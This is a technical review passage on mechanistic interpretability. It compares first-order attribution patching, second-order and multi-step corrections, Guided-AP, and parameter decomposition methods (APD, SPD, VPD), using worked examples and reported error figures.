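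They tested the score on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an error as large if it exceeded 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with large errors, but only 36% of the flagged components had large errors. These figures imply that large errors occurred in about 16% of all components and about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score worked much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where even a negligible error can be large relative to the effect.

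Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged components. They report that on GPT-2 this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. But ranking components by the score requires dᵀHd for every component, and half of dᵀHd is the one-step correction. Anyone who computes the scores exactly therefore already has the corrections. The score makes more sense as a way to choose which components need a better correction or an exact measurement.

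### When one step makes the estimate worse

In their main test, Zhang and Wang take the five attention heads with the largest exact effects on each prompt, average the absolute errors of the five estimates, and divide by the range of the exact effects. The tasks below are choosing the right name, as in Nanda's example, and recalling a fact. The last column is for integrated gradients, applied to each head separately with ten gradients.

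| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
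| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

On the name task, the error for Pythia-410M more than doubled with one step. Zhang and Wang attribute this to displacements so large that a quadratic curve no longer fits.

A second-order correction can make the estimate worse, as it does for the sigmoid when x moves from −2 to 4. The output rises by 0.863. The first-order estimate is 0.630, but the corrected estimate is 2.07, which is impossible for a function that stays between 0 and 1. The slope increases until x reaches 0 and then falls, but the correction uses the second derivative at −2 and so assumes that the slope keeps increasing all the way to 4.

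Dividing the displacement into K equal steps, and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each, reduces the error. With five steps, the estimate for the sigmoid is 0.884, close to the exact 0.863. Each step is K times shorter, so its cubic error is about K³ times smaller, and the total error over K steps falls roughly as 1/K². Five steps take ten backward passes per head, compared with two for a single step.

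On factual recall, the errors stayed high whatever the number of steps, and nonlinearity may not be the main reason. Zhang and Wang point out that integrated gradients along one head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of gradients grows. But for Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was 17.3% with ten gradients and 18.5% with 35. Unless the curves bend too sharply for 35 gradients to capture, much of the remaining error must have another source. One possibility is that the estimates and the exact measurements are for slightly different replacements, as in some of Dhawan's comparisons on the fly network.

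Some separate evidence of large errors comes from the forum post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, which reports that attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect of interventions in three model families. This range covers only the combinations of model and layer where the signal was clean enough to measure.

A large underestimate can hide an important component. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 helps detect repeated names. Its exact effect is 0.765, which ranks seventh among the model's 144 heads, but its first-order estimate is only 0.174, which ranks 27th. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This head's score is 1.32, so the threshold of 0.3 would have flagged it.

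Such changes are exceptions. Across all heads, the rank correlation between estimated and exact effects on this task was 0.568 before correction and 0.567 after. Rerunning the model for the top 30 heads would also have found head 11, without second derivatives.

The correction improved circuits on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Zhang and Wang compared the five-step version with edge attribution patching and EAP-IG in six combinations of model and task. The five-step version had the best CPR and CMD of the three methods in five of the combinations. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the name task, where the five-step version had a CPR of 2.15, compared with 3.29 for EAP-IG.

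### Curvature near the component and further on

Zhang and Wang argue that local corrections will always be inadequate because most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. Besides the weak correlation described earlier, they found that the second derivative of the output score was 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own activation function. When they tried to correct the estimates using only the neuron's own second derivative, the errors exceeded 750%.

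But the comparison leaves out the gradient at the neuron's output, which affects both the ratio and the correlation. Suppose everything after the neuron is linear. Doubling the neuron's outgoing weights then doubles the second derivative of the score without changing the neuron's activation function, so the ratio doubles even though all the curvature still comes from the neuron. A local correction that omits this gradient also has the wrong scale, so its failure is weak evidence about where the curvature is.

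Kramár and colleagues got most of AtP\*'s improvement for attention components by recomputing the softmax exactly, which is evidence that a nearby nonlinearity can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a swapped key, recomputing the softmax gives the exact change in the token's weight, −0.878. The first-order estimate was −0.020, and adding the second-order term only brings it to −0.098, about nine times too small.

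Second derivatives appear to reduce the error more than AtP\* does in Zhang and Wang's own comparison. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, the typical error was 4.4% without correction, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with one second-order step. For neurons measured before their activation function, the corresponding errors were 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%.

However, Zhang and Wang tested their own version of AtP\*, not the published one. They describe their version as making the softmax linear in the backward pass, whereas Kramár and colleagues calculate it exactly. Zhang and Wang also measured head outputs, which come after the softmax, so the main fix in AtP\*, recomputing the softmax, has nothing to correct there. That fix is suited to queries and keys, while the second-order term can correct moderate curvature anywhere downstream.

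### Correcting an estimate or measuring the effect

For a single component, an exact measurement takes less computation than the correction because it needs only one forward pass, while the correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper by Zhang, Wang and Zheng, timed both on Qwen3-8B. One Hessian-vector product took 0.13 seconds, about 15 times as long as one exact measurement (0.009 seconds). Part of the difference arose because the measurements ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

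The correction saves work only if one Hessian-vector product can be used for many components. Zhang and Wang suggest combining the displacements of all the components into one vector, multiplying it by the Hessian, and reading off each component's part of the result. However, each part then includes the component's interactions with all the others, which are absent when only one component changes.

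In the example of x₁x₂, the combined product gives each variable a correction of 3, which changes both first-order estimates from −6 to −3. The original estimates were exact, since removing either variable alone changes f by −6, so the correction makes both wrong. The new values match the integrated gradients scores in size because both methods divide the joint effect between the variables.

These interactions are large in practice. Pearlmutter suspected that the diagonal of the Hessian would matter less as networks grew. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports a similar pattern for attention heads in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio of a head's combined interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) to its own curvature was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152.

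Giving each displacement a random sign makes the interactions cancel on average over many products. But with a noise-to-curvature ratio of 77, it would take about 77², or 5,900, products to reduce the noise to the size of the curvature. Computing a separate product for each of the 1,152 heads would take less work.

Zhang and Wang leave unclear which calculation their claims about speed are based on. They count two backward passes per head for one step, but they also report that correcting all the components of Pythia-410M took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the first-order estimates, which is plausible only if the components share a product. They also call integrated gradients infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more because it takes ten backward passes per head. But they ran the five-step correction on those models, and by their own count it also takes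 ten passes per head.

Interactions also limit what we can conclude from an exact measurement. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that patching one component measures more than that component's own effect, because the result depends on the state of the others. For example, removing x₁ from x₁x₂ changes the output by −6 when x₂ is 3 but has no effect when x₂ is 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this dependence grows with the distance between the old and new activations and is negligible when the model is nearly linear between them. Even a perfectly corrected estimate may therefore hold only for the prompts that produced it.

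### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unmeasured components. Each measurement shows the error in one component's estimate, and other components may have similar errors. Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, relies on this similarity.

For each layer and prompt, Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements. It uses 64 of them on a sample of components with small, medium and large estimates, and adds the sample's median error to the estimate of every component it leaves unmeasured. It uses the other 192 on the components with the largest remaining estimates.

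If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.204. Adding the mean would make most estimates much worse. The sample must also be representative. When the experimenters took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

The table shows results for one task, choosing the right name, in layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. It reports error as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute exact effects.

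| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimates | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact measurement of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The second-order corrections reduced the error almost as much as measuring the largest estimates exactly, but they took at least seven times as long. Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly.

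Guided-AP also worked on models larger than those in Zhang and Wang's earlier paper, which had at most 9 billion parameters. On Qwen3-32B, its average error was 14% to 18% lower than when the experimenters spent the same time measuring the largest estimates. Some of the shared error came from rounding, and when the experimenters scored the same estimates against a more precise calculation of the output, the advantage fell to between 8% and 14%.

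Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order, except when the ranking ignores signs. Guided-AP therefore mostly improves the sizes of the estimates, and it found the ten most important neurons about as well as measuring the neurons with the largest estimates did.

A second version learns a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts and applies it to the head's estimated average effect on new prompts. On factual recall, 1,600 exact measurements across 50 prompts reduced the error of these averages by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no measurements on the new prompts. On the name task, the same procedure increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. The experimenters had mainly measured the heads with large estimates on each prompt, and a head's error on prompts where its estimate is large may differ from its usual error.

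## Attributing an output to parts of the weights

Pruning and attribution patching score parts defined by the network's architecture, such as weights, units and attention heads. These are not always the most useful parts, because a trained network may spread one operation over many units in several layers and use the same units for other operations. *Parameter decomposition* learns the parts instead. It writes the network's weights as a sum of *components*, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Each component has a value for every weight, so it is a direction in the space of all possible weights.

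Suppose a unit outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has weights (3, 1). These weights are the sum of component A, (2, 2), and component B, (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the output is 4, all of it from A. For the input (1, −1), the output is 2, all of it from B. Deleting either weight would change both outputs, even though each output comes from a single component.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

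*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components trained to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the output for any one input, and each must be simple. A simple component involves few layers and has matrices of low *rank*, meaning that their rows are combinations of only a few patterns.

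Finding out exactly which components an input needs would take a run of the network for every combination of deletions. With 100 components, that is about 10³⁰ runs. APD uses a first-order estimate instead. Deleting component P changes the weights from θ to θ − P, so the displacement is −P and the estimated change in an output f is

−∇f·P

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. If P contains only one weight, this is the gradient times the weight, as in pruning. For any other component, it is the sum of these products over all the weights. It is also a gate derivative like Mozer and Smolensky's, with the gate on a direction in weight space instead of a unit.

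A network usually has several outputs, so Braun and colleagues combine the estimates into one score:

score of P = √(average over outputs of (∇f·P)²)

Squaring removes the signs, so opposite effects on two outputs can't cancel. The score takes one backward pass per output, so a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens would need 50,000 passes.

In the example above, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. For the input (1, 1), A scores 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 and B scores 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Both scores are exact because the output is linear in the weights. With more layers, the output is no longer linear in the weights because the weights of different layers are multiplied together. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight quadruples the output, and the signed estimates for all the components add up to twice the output. This double counting does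 not necessarily affect APD, which uses only the order of the scores.

Each training step first runs the network normally and scores every component. APD then keeps the k components with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and runs the network again. Training adjusts the kept components so that the second output moves closer to the first. In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs, so an input that needs several components can use them. In one experiment k was 1.28, which allowed 2,621 uses of components across a batch of 2,048 inputs.

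### How a wrong score misleads training

When a pruning score is wrong, the network loses a part it needed, but retraining may repair the damage. In APD, a wrong score also changes the components that training produces.

Suppose the output is σ(u) + v, where σ is the sigmoid. Component A supplies u = 5 and component B supplies v = 0.1. Deleting A would lower the output by 0.49, but the sigmoid is nearly flat at 5, so A's score is only 0.03. B's score is 0.1. If k is 1, APD keeps only B, and the output is 0.6 instead of 1.09. Training then changes B to make up the difference, which B can do by taking over A's weights. This raises B's score, so APD becomes more likely to choose B again.

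The second run does show that something is missing, but the correction goes to the wrong component. As a partial safeguard, Braun and colleagues also train the second run in some experiments to match some of the network's internal activations, partly because their attributions are imperfect. They do not want to match all of them, because theory predicts that unused components add small amounts of noise inside the network, which later nonlinear units filter out.

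The second run also deletes nearly all the components together, whereas the score estimates the effect of deleting each one alone.

### Results on toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right components. One type of network compresses 5 inputs into 2 internal numbers, or 40 inputs into 10, and then reconstructs them. This is possible because few inputs are active at once. The right components are the columns of the weight matrix, one for each input. APD found nearly the right directions, but its components were about 7% to 11% too short.

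Another network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 ReLU neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD found a component for each function. To check these components, the experimenters deleted half of them at random. The error rose little when they spared the components for the active inputs and a lot when they did not. However, some components also helped compute another function. This happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

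Getting these results often took extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the gradient score, which is only a first-order approximation and becomes unreliable when gradients are small, as with a saturated softmax. They propose integrated gradients or learned masks as possible replacements. Their toy networks contain no softmax, so softmax saturation can't explain the difficulties there, though the kinks in the ReLUs might.

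### Learning how far each component can shrink

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient score with a prediction that can be tested during training. SPD also uses smaller parts, splitting each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For a 50 by 1,000 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. Subcomponents that are always active together can later be grouped into larger components.

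For each subcomponent, a small neural network predicts its *causal importance* g, a number from 0 to 1, for the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training penalises differences between the resulting output and the original, which pushes g up where the subcomponent matters. A separate penalty on g pushes it down elsewhere.

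Mozer and Smolensky kept their gates at 1, whereas SPD changes all of its gates at once, by different amounts, and runs the network to measure the effect. SPD uses gradients to train the subcomponents and the predictors, but not to estimate the effect of removing a subcomponent. If a predicted importance is too low, the random ablations damage the output, and training can then raise the prediction.

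Suppose two subcomponents each supply one input to the earlier function min(1, x₁ + x₂), and both inputs equal 1. Both gradients are zero, so a gradient score gives both subcomponents an importance of 0. If SPD did the same, their random multipliers would add up to less than 1 half the time, and the output would fall. Training therefore raises the importances until no permitted combination of multipliers lowers the output. Importances of 1 and 0 achieve this, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. A penalty that squares the importances favours the equal split, while one that takes their square roots favours relying on one subcomponent.

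Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the toy experiments. The table compares the learned components with the true columns in the networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. A perfect score is 1 in every column of the table.

| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 internal numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 internal numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

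SPD also succeeded on two kinds of network where APD had failed. One had an extra identity matrix in the middle, and the other computed 102 functions with 51 neurons across three layers. The results for the two- and three-layer networks still depended on the random starting values.

APD and SPD gave different results on the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part per function. APD split the matrix leading out of them in much the same way, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were active together and so acted as a single large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right, and they attribute APD's to a poor choice of k, not to its gradients. They were unsure beforehand what the right result was, so this case is weaker evidence for SPD than the columns in the table.

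### Several changes at once

It would be natural to credit SPD's success to dropping the gradient score. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that gradient attributions are often poor, citing the weak correlation found by Syed and colleagues and the randomisation tests of saliency maps. But they list three other likely reasons for the improvement:

- Nobody has to choose k, to which APD was very sensitive.
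- Every subcomponent can learn from every input, whereas APD compared outputs using only the top k.
- SPD needs no penalty for complexity, because its parts have rank one from the start. They think this penalty made APD's components too short.

They did not test these changes separately. A direct test would keep the rest of APD and replace only its score, for example with the exact effect of deleting each component. The toy results show that SPD is a better method, but not how much of APD's problems came from the first-order estimate.

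### Ablations chosen to do harm

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to Transformers. They gave the importance predictor access to other tokens, since the same word can matter in one place and not in another. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, about the sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing a few of the resulting directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. With so little data, most of the weights are unused, and training may create new computations in them instead of recovering the model's own. To discourage this, they also tested random subsets of layers while leaving the others in their original state.

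In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. These matrices hold about 28 million of the parameters, and nearly all the others encode the vocabulary. Their method, VPD, keeps SPD's random ablations but adds *adversarial* ones, chosen to change the output as much as possible. Random ablations rarely include the most harmful combination. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each affect the output by 0.01, half raising it and half lowering it. Shrinking them all by random amounts typically changes the output by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel, while deleting only those that raise it changes it by 50.

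VPD finds harmful combinations by taking small steps along the gradient of the damage with respect to the multipliers. A misleading gradient makes the search less effective, but VPD still measures the damage by running the ablated model.

The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. All the subcomponents together gave an average loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Randomly ablating the unimportant ones raised the loss to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training.

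Adversarial ablations did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Parts that VPD labels unimportant can therefore matter a lot in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an extensive search can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that the model is not really using.

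### Gradients as edges in a graph

VPD does not use gradient scores to decide what its subcomponents are, but Bushnaq and colleagues return to them to draw graphs of how the subcomponents interact. The strength of the edge from one subcomponent to another is

gradient × source's activation × source's causal importance

The source's activation measures how strongly the current input drives it, and the gradient measures how the target's activation changes with the source's. The product of these two factors is a first-order estimate of the source's effect on the target, with a baseline of zero. The third factor removes sources that don't matter for the input. Bushnaq and colleagues block every path through another subcomponent when calculating the gradient, so each edge shows only a direct effect.

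One graph explains why the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Ablation tests, not the edges, determine which subcomponents appear in the graph. Tests that included adversarial ablations left 150 subcomponents. Tests without them left only six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895, but adversarial ablations of the other subcomponents reduced this to less than 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out most of what the model does to reach it, including the parts that lower or raise the probability of other words.

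Bushnaq and colleagues checked some of the strongest edges by exact removal. Deleting the subcomponent with the largest positive edge to "her" changed the model's top prediction to "his". In another example, the model closes an angle bracket with probability 0.547. Deleting one of the two subcomponents with the largest edges to that answer lowered the probability to 0.158, deleting the other lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. These checks support the strongest edges in two examples, but they can't show whether other important subcomponents have edges that are too weak. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that edges will be too weak where a softmax is saturated.

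Bushnaq and colleagues also stress that a graph of attributions between subcomponents does not describe the model's computation. Nobody could calculate the model's output from it, because each edge reduces the relationship between two subcomponents to one number for one prompt. For example, x and ReLU(x − 1) both have a slope of 1 at x = 3, so both would give an edge of strength 3 (the slope times x), even though raising x from 0 to 1 changes only the first. To describe the computation, researchers would have to work out the function behind each edge, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to do this for the neurons in the MLP layers.
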